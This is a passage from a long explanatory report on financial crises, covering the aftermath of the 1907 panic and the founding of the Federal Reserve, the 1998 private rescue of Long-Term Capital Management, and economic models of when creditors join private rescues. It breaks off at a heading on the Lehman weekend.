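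Railroad bond prices are less informative about whether Morgan stopped the panic. Yields rose even on bonds his firm had underwritten, though less than on others, so his loans had not reversed the bond market's decline. He continued to help his clients, however. In late December, when the Canada Southern railroad could not refinance $14 million of bonds due on January 1, his firm agreed to underwrite new notes at 6 percent. The railroad was part of the network of the New York Central, a client of his since 1879.

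Fewer than 75 banks nationwide closed because of the panic, compared with more than 500 in 1893. In New York City, however, 13 banks and trust companies closed, up from three in 1893. Morgan's loans probably kept this number down, but the comparison with 1893 cannot show by how much, because the earlier panic began in the interior and the later one in New York.

### The damage that remained

Customers went without cash for more than two months. Trust companies never formally restricted payments, but they paid depositors with certified checks that could be collected only through the clearinghouse. Between August 22 and December 19, the city's trust companies lost more than $200 million in deposits, over 36 percent of their total. Some of this money moved to national banks, whose deposits rose by nearly $70 million between August and early December.

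Industrial production fell by about 17 percent from 1907 to 1908, and total output by about 12 percent. Moen and Tallman consider this contraction the most severe in American history apart from the Great Depression, although the economy recovered in little more than a year. A recession had begun before the panic, so the panic did not cause all of the loss. Total output also fell by about 12 percent after the panic of 1893, but by only about 7 percent in the downturn of 1896, which involved no banking crisis.

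In *Economic Effects of Runs on Early "Shadow Banks"*, Frydman, Hilt and Zhou (2015) compared companies with ties to different trust companies to find out whether the runs themselves hurt the wider economy. In the years after the panic, companies tied to the worst-hit trusts invested less, paid lower dividends, earned lower profits and faced higher borrowing costs than companies without such ties.

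Comparing firms affiliated with the trust companies to other firms could mislead if the runs had started because the affiliated firms were already in trouble. Frydman and colleagues argue that the runs had an unrelated cause, so the later differences more likely reflect damage to the affiliated firms' source of finance. They measured how much worse these firms did than others, not the total cost of the panic. But their finding means that keeping a trust company open did not fully protect the businesses that depended on it, because a trust company that had lost a large share of its deposits had less to lend.

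### Why New York's bankers came to want a central bank

Before 1907, the New York clearinghouse had dealt mainly with panics that threatened its own members. But by 1907 trust companies held nearly a third of the city's deposits, and they had turned down membership in 1903. The clearinghouse would have required them to keep cash equal to 10 percent of their deposits. This was less than half of what national banks had to hold, but the trust companies thought easier check clearing was not worth keeping that much cash.

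The trust companies were outside the clearinghouse but still financially connected to its members. They kept about $100 million with banks, mostly national banks in New York, and withdrew more than $30 million of it during the panic. When they called in their loans to brokers, they also endangered the collateral behind the banks' own call loans. Moen and Tallman argue that this changed the bankers' minds about a central bank, because the clearinghouse could no longer control the risks its members faced.

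Other explanations give less weight to the trust companies. Wicker credits Nelson Aldrich, a Republican senator from Rhode Island, who studied European central banks because Europe seemed to have fewer crises. The political scientist Lawrence Broz argues that New York's bankers wanted a central bank so they could compete in international markets. Tallman points out that all three explanations could be true. Bankers could want both protection from trust companies and more foreign business, and still need a politician to get a law passed.

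It might have been possible to prevent another panic without a central bank. Chicago's trust companies belonged to the city's clearinghouse and remained relatively stable in 1907. Requiring New York's trust companies to join their city's clearinghouse might therefore have removed the main source of trouble, although the two cities' trust companies may have differed in other ways. Wicker goes further and argues that the New York clearinghouse and its largest members had enough resources to stop panics, and that their failure to use them was a failure of the institution. However, the clearinghouse's members could not create new cash, and in 1907 they had to wait weeks for gold.

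### Emergency currency, the Federal Reserve and the crisis of 1914

Congress first tried a limited remedy, the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 1908, which allowed groups of national banks to issue emergency currency against securities and business loans. Members of each group shared liability for the notes, much as clearinghouse members did for loan certificates, and a rising tax encouraged banks to retire them quickly. Unlike the New York clearinghouse's certificates, these notes could legally be given to customers, and the government backed them.

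The Act set up a commission, led by Aldrich, to study permanent reform. In December 1913 the Federal Reserve Act created a system of regional reserve banks that could issue new currency and lend to member banks against good short-term business paper. Moen and Tallman describe clearinghouse loan certificates as the forerunners of these loans. The new system was a standing source of cash, so banks no longer had to wait for a committee of competitors to declare an emergency. National banks had to join, but trust companies could still stay out.

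Fohlin (2024), in *Rethinking the Lender of Last Resort*, finds that American money market rates stabilized about six years before the Federal Reserve, after the French gold imports and the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, and that the Federal Reserve's founding made little further difference to funding markets. Economists commonly credit the Federal Reserve with ending the market's long history of volatile and strongly seasonal interest rates. If Fohlin is right, the promise of emergency currency may have calmed lenders before any bank issued it, as Thornton and later writers expected of a credible lender of last resort. But the gold and the Act came within months of each other, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

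The first serious test of the emergency currency came in the summer of 1914, when war broke out in Europe and the New York Stock Exchange closed. The reserve banks did not open until November. Banks issued Aldrich-Vreeland currency, and the New York clearinghouse issued loan certificates for the last time. Banks could settle with one another in certificates, as before, and pay their customers in government-backed notes.

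In 1963, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz suggested that the emergency currency had prevented a panic in 1914. Tallman calls the claim controversial for its time and notes that an amendment had allowed banks to count the currency toward their required reserves. The currency did remove a weakness obvious in 1907, when bankers had no legal way to turn sound loans into money the public could spend. But it does not deserve all the credit, because closing the stock exchange also kept investors from dumping shares there, and the certificates eased settlements between banks.

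## September 1998: the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

In September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the fund's main creditors to its offices, and 14 of them put $3.6 billion of their own money into the fund. The New York Fed did not lend to LTCM, although the United States had had a central bank for more than eighty years.

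Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a private investment partnership for wealthy investors. John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the securities firm Salomon Brothers, founded it in February 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fund earned 20 percent in its first year, more than 40 percent in each of the next two and 17 percent in 1997, according to *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, an essay by Fleming and Liu on the Federal Reserve's history website.

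### A bet on a narrower spread

LTCM looked for pairs of similar securities whose prices had moved unusually far apart, then bought the cheaper one and shorted the more expensive one. In one typical trade, it bought an older two-year Treasury note and shorted the newest one, which was almost identical but easier to sell. McDonough (1998), the president of the New York Fed, described another example to Congress, in which the fund would buy corporate bonds and short Treasury bonds when the gap between their yields (the spread) was wider than in recent years, expecting it to narrow again.

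Suppose corporate bonds yield 6 percent and Treasury bonds 5 percent, a spread of one percentage point. The fund buys $1 million of corporate bonds and shorts $1 million of Treasuries. Assume that either bond loses about 7 percent of its price when its yield rises by one point. If all interest rates rise by a point, the fund loses $70,000 on the corporate bonds and gains $70,000 on the Treasuries, so changes in the general level of rates hardly affect it. If the spread narrows by a tenth of a point, it gains $7,000.

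That is a return of only 0.7 percent on $1 million, so the fund borrowed heavily. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the fund's assets at 28 times its capital. The table applies that ratio to the example, ignoring interest.

| Change in the spread | Result with $1 million of each bond | Result with $28 million of each bond | Return on $1 million of capital, with borrowing |
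|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows by 0.1 point | +$7,000 | +$196,000 | +20% |
| Widens by 0.1 point | −$7,000 | −$196,000 | −20% |
| Widens by 0.25 point | −$17,500 | −$490,000 | −49% |
| Widens by 0.5 point | −$35,000 | −$980,000 | −98% |

Such borrowing was rare among hedge funds, most of which had assets of less than twice their capital, but common on Wall Street. Goldman Sachs had assets of 34 times its capital and Merrill Lynch 30 times, but the securities firms held less volatile assets and had other sources of income. LTCM also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the amount at risk in most such contracts, but it roughly indicates how many firms had to trade with the fund.

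LTCM's lenders often let it trade without an initial margin, the deposit that protects a lender if prices move against the borrower. GAO attributes this to the partners' reputations, several prosperous years and competition for the fund's business. Each lender monitored its own loans and collateral, but none knew how much the fund had borrowed elsewhere. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions, which left $4.8 billion of capital to absorb losses.

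On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payments on its debt. Investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought Treasuries, and spreads widened almost everywhere at once. LTCM had relied on trading in many countries to limit its risk, but GAO points out that it had made much the same bet in each of them. The fund lost 44 percent of its capital in August, and on September 2 it told its investors that it was down 52 percent for the year. In the example above, a spread that widened by little more than a quarter of a point would have caused the same loss.

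Losses also made the fund more fragile, because its capital shrank faster than its assets. In late August it had $125 billion of assets on $2.3 billion of capital, a ratio of 54 to 1, according to *How a Big Hedge Fund Marketed Its Expertise, Shrouded Its Risks* (Lipin, Murray and Schlesinger, *Wall Street Journal*, 1998). A month later it had sold assets down to $80 billion, but its capital had fallen to about $600 million, and the ratio had passed 130 to 1.

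### Why every counterparty would have rushed to get out

LTCM had more than 75 counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades. Many had lent to it through repurchase agreements, in which the fund sold a bond to a bank and promised to buy it back a few days later at a slightly higher price. The bond served as collateral.

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, a judge freezes its assets so that creditors cannot seize them one by one. As Lipin and colleagues explain, the law exempted repurchase agreements and swaps, a common type of derivative, from this freeze. If LTCM had defaulted, creditors holding these contracts could have sold their collateral immediately, and they would all have been selling similar bonds.

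Suppose a bank has lent the fund $100 million against bonds worth $102 million. If it sells before anyone else, it recovers the whole loan. If all the lenders sell at once and the price falls by 10 percent, it gets $91.8 million and loses $8.2 million. If it waits until the others have sold and the price has fallen by 20 percent, it loses $18.4 million. The bank would be as well off waiting if it could be sure that the other lenders would wait and that someone would rescue the fund. Without that assurance, it does best to sell first, like the depositors in Diamond's example.

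Derivatives added to the pressure because banks often used contracts with LTCM to offset risks they had taken elsewhere. If LTCM failed, these banks would all have to find replacements at once, in competition with each other.

Before the Fed stepped in, several banks discussed closing out their positions, which would have cost most of them only a few million dollars in fees as long as the others did not do the same. One bank's chief executive told the *Journal* that if any large firm had pulled out, "you'd just have a run."

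LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose $3 billion to $5 billion between them if it defaulted. McDonough testified that these losses alone did not justify the Fed's involvement. He was more worried about investors who had never dealt with LTCM but owned the same kinds of bonds. A fire sale would have cut the value of their holdings. He also thought some credit markets might stop working for a day or longer, which would make it more expensive for American businesses to borrow.

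Mayer (1998), in *Perspective on Finance*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, doubted that there would have been a fire sale. He argued that the lenders did not need cash, so they could have kept the bonds they seized or borrowed against them. Nobody would have forced them to sell, but a bank that kept the bonds would have taken over LTCM's bet in a falling market and would still have had to replace its derivatives contracts with LTCM. Mayer also thought the banks knew so little about their own exposures that a sudden failure would have caused weeks or months of confusion and a worse market reaction than the one that occurred.

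### From the visit to the agreement

LTCM's partners spent the first weeks of September looking for new capital. George Soros's funds discussed putting in $500 million but declined. With each approach, one more potential investor learned that the fund was in trouble.

On Friday, September 18, McDonough telephoned senior Wall Street executives about the state of the markets, and every one brought up LTCM. The fund's partners offered to show the Fed their positions. On Sunday Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, went to the fund's offices in Connecticut with Gary Gensler, an assistant secretary of the Treasury. They found that the positions were much larger than other traders imagined and that the fund was struggling to reduce them. The Fed had no authority over hedge funds. Unlike Morgan's examiners in 1907, who had a few hours to inspect the books, its officials did not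 examine the fund's books and relied on what the partners told them.

Early on Tuesday, September 22, Fisher met representatives of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms that he believed knew most about LTCM and had a strong interest in a solution. They brought in the Swiss bank UBS as a fourth. The four firms set up three working groups, none of which included anyone from the Fed. Two groups studied whether firms could move the fund's bond and share positions onto their own books. By the afternoon they had concluded that this was not feasible, which is unsurprising given that the fund had more than 60,000 trades. The third group proposed a consortium that would put new capital into LTCM and leave the positions where they were. All four firms regarded this as a last resort.

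They presented the plan to a wider group of 13 firms at 8:30 that evening and agreed to meet again at 10:00 the next morning. Time was short because the fund could have defaulted as early as Wednesday.

Shortly before Wednesday's meeting, one of the four told McDonough that a group of investors was about to bid for the fund. McDonough confirmed this with a member of the group and suspended the consortium's talks. The bidders were Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway ($3 billion), the insurer American International Group ($700 million), and Goldman Sachs ($300 million), which was also helping to design the competing consortium. They offered the existing owners $250 million and would then put $3.75 billion into the fund and take sole control.

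The offer reached LTCM at about 11:30 and expired at 12:30. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a letter to three senators, reports the partners' explanation for not accepting. They said they could not sell the fund without its investors' approval, which they could not get within an hour, and that Berkshire's representatives could not change the terms. McDonough had urged an LTCM official to take the offer seriously. He warned that the consortium might never come together and said that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush." He later described this conversation "as close to the edge as any central banker should ever go."

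The consortium's talks resumed after one o'clock. *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks to Ante* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998), also in the *Journal*, describes the bargaining. Herbert Allison, the president of Merrill Lynch, proposed that each firm pay about $250 million. The firms debated whether LTCM's collapse would endanger the financial system, and then each representative in turn announced what his firm would pay. Most offered $250 million, but a few said they had little at stake and offered about $100 million. The total was about $500 million short. After a break, the others pressed the reluctant firms to pay more, with little success, so the largest contributors each added $50 million. The firms reached agreement at about six o'clock.

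### Who paid, and on what terms

Two days after the agreement, the *Journal* published a list of rescuers that included the French bank Crédit Agricole, at $100 million. GAO found that Crédit Agricole had declined to contribute. The contributions in GAO's account add up to $3.625 billion, the same total that Fleming and Liu give.

| Firm | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase Manhattan, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, Salomon Smith Barney, UBS | $300 million each |
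| Société Générale | $125 million |
| Lehman Brothers, Paribas | $100 million each |
| Bear Stearns, Crédit Agricole | Nothing |

For the large contributors, the payment was a reasonable investment even if they had no concern for the wider market. Some expected to lose $300 million to $500 million if LTCM failed. Each put in $300 million and had a good chance of getting it back.

A firm would have done even better if the rescue had gone ahead without its money, as it did without money from Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole. Bear Stearns was LTCM's main broker, handling its trades and lending, so it must have had a stake in the outcome. The consortium had no way to punish free riding, whereas the New York clearinghouse had suspended the Chemical National Bank in 1873 for refusing certificates. The rescue still succeeded because the eleven largest contributors were willing to cover the shortfall.

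The consortium also did not try to divide the cost by each firm's size or exposure, whereas the clearinghouse had divided losses by capital and surplus. UBS, which wrote off $678.5 million on its dealings with LTCM, paid the same as Barclays. A default was perhaps hours away, and a flat amount was easier to agree on than a formula that required every firm to disclose its position.

In return, the 14 firms received 90 percent of the fund, and the old owners kept 10 percent. The firms intended to stay for three years. Six of them sent representatives to LTCM's offices with authority over investments, risk, pay and hiring. The partners still managed the fund day to day, on limited salaries and without bonuses, and gave the consortium an option to buy half of their management company for a nominal sum. According to the 1999 report, the value of the partners' own stake fell from $1.6 billion at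 the beginning of the year to $30 million by November.

The consortium put in its $3.6 billion as capital, which cut LTCM's ratio of assets to capital from more than 130 to 1 to about 19 to 1. A further small loss would no longer wipe out the fund, so its counterparties had less reason to run. A loan of the same size would have let LTCM meet its lenders' demands for a while, but left it with only about $600 million of capital to support $80 billion of assets.

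The consortium got its money back sooner than planned. By April 1999 the fund had gained 22 percent since the rescue, though the gain had slipped to 14.1 percent by the end of June. The fund then returned $1 billion to the consortium and about $300 million to earlier investors, as CNNfn's *Pay back for LTCM* (1999) reported. It returned another $1.6 billion in September and the remaining $925 million or so in December, and the partners then began to close the fund.

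The repayment is evidence that LTCM's assets were worth more than a fire sale would have raised. It does not prove that the fund would have recovered without help, because markets calmed in the meantime, partly due to the rescue and interest rate cuts.

### How private was it?

The rescue was private by this report's definition. McDonough told Congress that no Federal Reserve official had pressured anyone, that "not one penny of public money was spent or committed," and that nobody had discussed public guarantees. The consortium's members confirmed to GAO that the New York Fed had not taken part in negotiating the terms.

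The Fed brought the creditors into one room, saw the fund's positions as a whole and, through Fisher, explained why they had to act quickly. The creditors had not managed any of this themselves. No single lender had seen all the positions, and according to Mayer, the bankers were surprised to see one another because none had known how much the others had at stake. Banks that had been thinking of closing out their positions dropped the idea when the Fed became involved. New York Fed officials told GAO that the creditors would probably not have cooperated without the Fed.

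GAO found no evidence of direct pressure but thought the invitation might have created indirect pressure. The Fed supervised three of the rescuers, Bankers Trust, Chase and J.P. Morgan. All but one of the 14 were primary dealers in government securities, and all but two traded foreign currency with the New York Fed. At least ten had applications pending before the Federal Reserve, including for proposed mergers, or filed them later. A bank in that position might worry that the Fed would remember a refusal.

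The pattern of payments suggests that this pressure was not decisive. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, securities firms outside the Fed's supervision of banks, paid as much as the three banks it supervised. Bear Stearns, another primary dealer, refused to contribute. Some members told GAO that they had joined to limit their own losses, and most said that LTCM's failure could have harmed many markets. They would probably have said the same if they had felt pressured, but the losses they faced make their answers believable.

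Monetary policy is harder to separate from the rescue. On September 23, the day of the agreement, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan suggested that he might soon cut interest rates. The Fed cut them at the end of the month and again in October to steady the markets. Lower rates made it cheaper to hold bonds with borrowed money and encouraged investors to take risks again. A fund betting on narrower spreads needed both. The firms that invested $3.6 billion could reasonably have expected some help of this kind.

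The lower interest rates were available to everyone, though, and the Fed might have cut them even if LTCM had failed. The cuts resemble the Treasury's bond purchases of 1890 more than its deposits of 1907, which went to the banks that were financing Morgan's loans. The money was private, but the creditors did not organize themselves, and they invested in a market that the Fed was trying to revive.

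### Did markets think the banks were in danger?

If LTCM's failure would have brought down its creditors, other banks should have hesitated to lend to them. Furfine (2002) tested this in *The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* by studying unsecured overnight loans between banks. No list of these loans existed, so he identified them from payments over the Federal Reserve's transfer system. If Bank A sent Bank B $10 million on Tuesday and Bank B sent back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, he counted a loan at 5.5 percent. He found 781,675 such loans in 1998.

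Furfine focused more on the amounts lent than on interest rates. A bank with a 1 percent chance of failing overnight would have to pay more than 3,600 percent a year to compensate its lenders. No bank would borrow at that rate, so others stop lending to a bank in serious danger. For each of 164 active banks, he compared borrowing during the crisis with the bank's normal borrowing in the first half of the year.

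Nine of the banks in his data were linked to the rescue. From September 2 to 17, when LTCM's losses were public but the Fed was not yet involved, their borrowing was close to normal. From September 18 to 23, they borrowed 0.42 standard deviations less than other very large banks, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual levels, and they did not pay more for the money they borrowed. They also lent 0.66 standard deviations more and accepted about 0.05 percentage points less interest. A bank that cannot borrow enough would normally lend less, so these banks seem to have chosen to hold safer or more liquid assets.

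One other explanation is that lenders did fear a failure but expected the government to step in. Furfine calculated how sure they would have had to be. Suppose the chance of a bank failing overnight rose by 1 in 20,000. To make up for it, a lender would want about 1.8 percentage points of extra interest a year (360 ÷ 20,000). If the bank would pay at most 0.25 points extra, the lender would continue only if it put the chance of a government rescue at 86 percent or more:

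(1 − q) × 1.8 ≤ 0.25, so q ≥ 0.86

Furfine thought this degree of confidence unlikely, because a 1991 law had made it harder for the government to protect a failed bank's large creditors. He also found no sign that the nine banks had turned to smaller, less well-informed lenders.

As Furfine reports, Kho, Lee and Stulz (2000) found that the future rescuers' shares fell sharply around September 2, when LTCM's August losses became known, while those of other large banks did not. Three weeks before the rescue, investors could therefore already tell which banks LTCM had put at risk. The two studies are consistent, because any large loss hurts a bank's shareholders, while its overnight lenders suffer only if it fails. Markets apparently expected LTCM's creditors to lose money but survive.

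This weakens any claim that the Fed saved major banks from failing, but McDonough had testified that none of the firms would have failed even if they had suffered the losses LTCM predicted. He argued that markets could seize up, which Furfine could not test with data on overnight loans to nine banks. Furfine's data also excluded the four large securities firms in the consortium, because they had no accounts at the Fed. Those firms borrowed heavily and depended on the markets that McDonough was worried about.

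### Dowd's criticism and the Fed's defense

Members of Congress attacked the rescue within days. At a House hearing on October 1, Bernie Sanders called it a "bailout for billionaires", and Spencer Bachus asked why rich investors should get help that the government denied to farmers, small businesses and mothers on welfare.

In a 1999 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Kevin Dowd argued that LTCM would not have failed even without the Fed's involvement and that the Fed had exaggerated what a failure would do to the markets. He also thought that this involvement had won LTCM's shareholders and managers a better deal than they could otherwise have had, and that it would encourage calls for more regulation.

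The rival offer is the best evidence for his first point. Buffett's group was ready to put almost $4 billion into the fund, and if the partners had had no alternative, they might have found a lawful way to accept. But the offer came only on the last morning and gave them an hour to accept, and one of the three bidders had learned about the fund's condition partly through the talks the Fed had convened. The bidders might not have returned with terms the partners could legally accept before the fund ran out of cash.

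Dowd's claim about the better deal holds up well. The consortium paid $3.625 billion for 90 percent of the fund, which valued the whole at about $4 billion and the old owners' 10 percent at about $400 million. Buffett's group had offered them $250 million. McDonough was right that the owners had "taken a severe hit", but they took it in the market before the rescue. The consortium bought in at roughly the current value of the fund's assets, without demanding a discount even though nobody else would provide the money. These terms were less severe than Bagehot's rule of lending at a very high rate, although the partners lost control of the fund. McDonough had encouraged the partners to take Buffett's lower offer.

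The Fed argued that the timing made LTCM's troubles dangerous to markets. McDonough said he might have judged differently if Russia's default had not just shaken credit markets. Greenspan told the same hearing that 18 months earlier LTCM's troubles "might scarcely have caused a ripple in financial markets", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). Dowd and the Fed were both judging something that did not happen. The studies by Furfine and by Kho and colleagues settle only the narrower question of whether the banks would have survived.

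Both sides took moral hazard seriously. The partners lost almost everything they had invested, so few fund managers would want the same outcome. The lenders are the greater concern, because the rescue spared them the full losses from their careless lending. Fleming and Liu reply that the creditors paid for the rescue themselves, which should have limited the moral hazard. It did so only in part, because the creditors got their money back and avoided the losses a default would have caused.

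Furfine looked for signs of moral hazard in the rates banks paid after the rescue. From September 24 to the end of the year, large, complex American banks outside the consortium borrowed overnight at rates about 0.042 percentage points lower than before, relative to other banks. They also borrowed more, so lenders must have become more willing to lend to them. LTCM's creditors paid about 0.038 points more. The lower rates might mean that lenders now expected the Fed to help any very large bank in trouble, but Furfine could not rule out that lenders approved of banks that had stayed away from LTCM. The reduction saved a bank only about $117 a night on a loan of $100 million, though Furfine considered the resulting gap between these banks and LTCM's creditors substantial because the two groups had previously paid similar rates.

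The argument resumed after the 2008 financial crisis. In a column quoted in The New Republic's *Is Long-term Capital To Blame For Today's Crisis?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the rescue had led creditors to believe the Fed would cover their losses on loans to unsound institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations' reply, *Relitigating 1998 at the end of 2008*, doubted that letting LTCM fail would have taught them otherwise. It argued that if the failure had endangered a large bank or securities firm, officials would probably have saved that firm, and creditors would have felt even safer lending to it.

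Uncertainty about LTCM's fate disrupted markets while its creditors were negotiating. Fleming and Liu think this suggests a need for an established procedure for handling failing financial firms, so that the Fed would not have to assemble private rescuers at the last minute.

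## 2000 to 2023: models of private rescue, and the attempts for Lehman Brothers and First Republic

LTCM's creditors saved the fund even though two of the 16 firms in the talks paid nothing. Economists have since worked out how many firms can refuse to pay before a private rescue fails, and which firms have reason to pay. Their models help explain the failed attempts to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 and First Republic Bank in 2023.

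### How many firms can refuse

Suppose ten firms have lent to the same debtor. Each will lose 50 if the debtor fails, and saving it costs 300. The ten would lose 500 between them, so a rescue leaves them 200 better off. If they split the cost equally, each pays 30 to avoid losing 50.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Gain to each firm that pays | Gain to each firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
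| 10 | 30 | 20 | – |
| 9 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 7 | 42.9 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | −10 | No rescue |

As in the earlier example of ten banks, each firm would gain by free riding. If one drops out, the other nine have to pay only 3.3 more each, so they have little reason to abandon the rescue. If four refuse, the remaining six pay 50 each and only break even. If a fifth refuses, the last five would have to pay 60 each to avoid losing 50, so they give up and all ten lose 50.

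The smallest workable group is therefore six. While more than six firms are willing to pay, the rescue can proceed without any one of them, so each is tempted to hold back. Once only six are left, a single refusal would end the rescue, but those six gain nothing from the rescue. Every firm would like to be one of the four that stay out, but if five stay out, the debtor fails.

### Why linked firms help one another

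Links between firms spread losses, but Leitner (2005) argues in *Financial Networks* that they also give healthy firms a reason to help weak ones. Firms might therefore want to create such links in advance as insurance.

In his model, each firm has a random amount of cash and a project that needs an investment of 1 and returns R. Firms cannot make binding promises to share their cash, because a court could not check how much a firm was able to raise at short notice. If firms are linked, each firm's project succeeds only if all the linked firms invest in their own projects.

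Suppose one firm has 2 units of cash and another has none. If they are not linked, the first firm can invest 1 for a return of R and keep the other 1, ending with R + 1. Giving 1 away would leave it with only R, so it refuses. If they are linked, the first firm's project fails unless the other firm invests too. The first firm then ends with 2 if it keeps its cash and R if it shares, so it will share if R is at least 2, even though no contract obliges it to.

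No firm will give up more than it would lose by refusing. Leitner shows that a linked group of n firms can therefore save itself only if

min(e₁, R) + min(e₂, R) + … + min(eₙ, R) ≥ n

where e is each firm's cash. Four firms need 4 in total. If R is 2.5 and two of the firms have 2 each, both will give 1 away and all four projects go ahead. But if one firm has all 4, it would have to give away 3 and end up with 2.5, which is less than the 4 it already has. It refuses, and all the projects fail even though the group had enough cash.

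Adding members can raise or lower a group's chance of survival. Suppose R is 2 and each firm has a 60 percent chance of having 2 and otherwise has nothing. A firm alone survives 60 percent of the time. A pair needs only one lucky member, so it survives 84 percent of the time. A group of three needs two lucky members, so it survives only 65 percent of the time. In a very large group, luck averages out, so the group almost always survives if the cash its members are willing to use averages more than 1 each, and almost always collapses if it averages less.

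In Leitner's model, a coordinator proposes the payments, and the rescue goes ahead only if every firm accepts. Under this rule, none of the ten firms in the earlier example would refuse, because each would lose 50 by doing so. But the rule works only if each firm believes that the other nine would abandon the rescue if it refused, even though they would still benefit from going ahead. Morgan made a similar threat believable in 1907 by tying the trust companies' loan to the sale of a steel company. Leitner cites LTCM as an example of a coordinated private rescue, but its rescuers did not insist that everyone pay.

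### Failure has to destroy something

Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, found that solvent banks have no incentive to save a failing one unless its failure destroys value, because otherwise a rescue produces no gain for them to share.

The debtor in the ten-firm example might owe 100 to each firm, 1,000 in all, and have assets of 700. If it could close down at no cost, it would pay each creditor 70, and each would lose 30. Saving it would also cost each creditor 30, so they would gain nothing. The creditors would lose 50 each only if failure destroyed another 200, for example through legal costs and fire sales, and avoiding that loss is the whole gain from the rescue.

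Some failures come from a lack of trust, and preventing them can ultimately cost rescuers nothing. *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) studies firms whose debts form a cycle. Suppose Banks A and B each have 10 of other assets and owe each other 100. If both pay, both are solvent. But if each expects to receive almost nothing from the other, neither can pay in full, and both fail. If failure destroys half of a bank's assets, each ends up paying the other only 10.

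A lender can break the cycle by lending 90 to A. A then pays B the 100 it owes, B pays A, and A repays the lender. Jackson and Pernoud show that rescuers can fully recover money used to break such cycles, but not money used to cover a shortfall in a firm's assets. The banks could also cancel the two debts against each other, much as New York's banks did with checks starting in 1853.

Even when a rescue is worthwhile, the other firms may be too weak to pay for it. Jackson and Pernoud (2025), in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*, argue that linked banks have an incentive to choose similar investments, because a bank benefits most from staying solvent when its partners can pay what they owe it. The banks with the most reason to help a failing bank are therefore likely to be in trouble at the same time.

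### Would the state really walk away?

Firms may also refuse because they expect the government to pay. In *Bail-Ins and Bailouts*, Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz (2022) model this as a three-step negotiation. A regulator proposes how much each bank should pay and how much public money to add. The banks accept or refuse. If any refuse, the regulator can cover their shares with public money, pay for the whole rescue, or let the debtor fail.

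The model assumes that the regulator knows every bank's finances and cannot commit in advance to a course of action. The regulator chooses whatever does the least harm to the economy, so banks ignore any threat it would not want to carry out. If a full public rescue would do less harm than a failure, the banks pay nothing toward the rescue.

In the ten-firm example, failure destroys 200. A public rescue costs 300, but that money mostly moves from taxpayers to creditors. Society's loss is the harm done by raising it, for instance through taxes that discourage work. If raising each dollar does 50 cents of harm, society loses 150 from a full public rescue. This is less than the 200 lost through failure, so the threat to withhold the rescue is not credible.

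If the extra harm is 80 cents, a public rescue costs society 240. Letting the debtor fail costs 200, so the regulator's threat to do so is believable, and it can ask some banks to pay up to 50 each. If one bank pays, public money has to cover the other 250, at a cost to society of 200, which is no better than letting the debtor fail. If two pay, the public share falls to 200 and its cost to society to 160, so the regulator goes ahead with the rescue. Each of the two banks knows that the rescue depends on its payment. A third would refuse, knowing that the rescue would go ahead anyway.

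| Extra harm per public dollar | Is the threat believable? | Banks that pay | Private money | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | No | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| $0.80 | Yes | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| $1.50 | Yes | 4 | 200 | 100 |
| $4.00 or more | Yes | 6 | 300 | 0 |

The table applies the model to the example and leaves out fire sales. The rescue is wholly private only in the last row, where six banks pay. Six is also the size of the smallest workable group in the first table. A state with no legal power to spend money would be an extreme case of the last row.

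When banks differ, the regulator first asks those that would lose most to contribute. If it could bind itself in advance never to pay for the whole rescue, banks would contribute even when its threat not to pay would otherwise be empty. If it could also commit to abandoning the rescue after a single refusal, no bank could free ride, as Leitner's all-or-nothing rule assumes.

### The shape of the network

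Firms can free ride more easily when more of them share the loss. Suppose a rescue costs 300. If two creditors each stood to lose 250, neither would pay the 300 alone, so a refusal by either would end the rescue. With 50 creditors losing 10 each, 20 could refuse and the other 30 could still pay 10 each and break even. Bernard and colleagues therefore find that banks contribute more in sparse networks, where losses fall on a few of them.

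A network's shape also affects whether the state can credibly refuse to help. When a bank has many creditors, they can absorb a small loss between them, and the state can safely stay out. But a large loss spreads through the whole system, so the banks know the state will have to act. In a sparse network, even a small loss can ruin a creditor, but a larger one does not spread much further, so the state's threat to stay out becomes more credible as the loss grows.

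Denser networks do better in other models. In Leitner's, firms help each other only because they are linked. Kanik, in *From Lombard Street to Wall Street*, finds that private contributions help most when banks owe each other moderate amounts spread as widely as possible. In his model, the regulator responds to a large shock by letting the first banks fail and protecting the rest, which is easier when losses are widely spread.

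Working out which banks to save can itself be difficult. Egressy and Wattenhofer (2021) proved in *Bailouts in Financial Networks* that the problem is NP-hard, even for one bank that only wants to protect its own value, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With 20 failing banks, there are more than a million combinations of banks to save, and bankers meeting over a weekend have time to consider only a few simple plans.

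### The Lehman weekend

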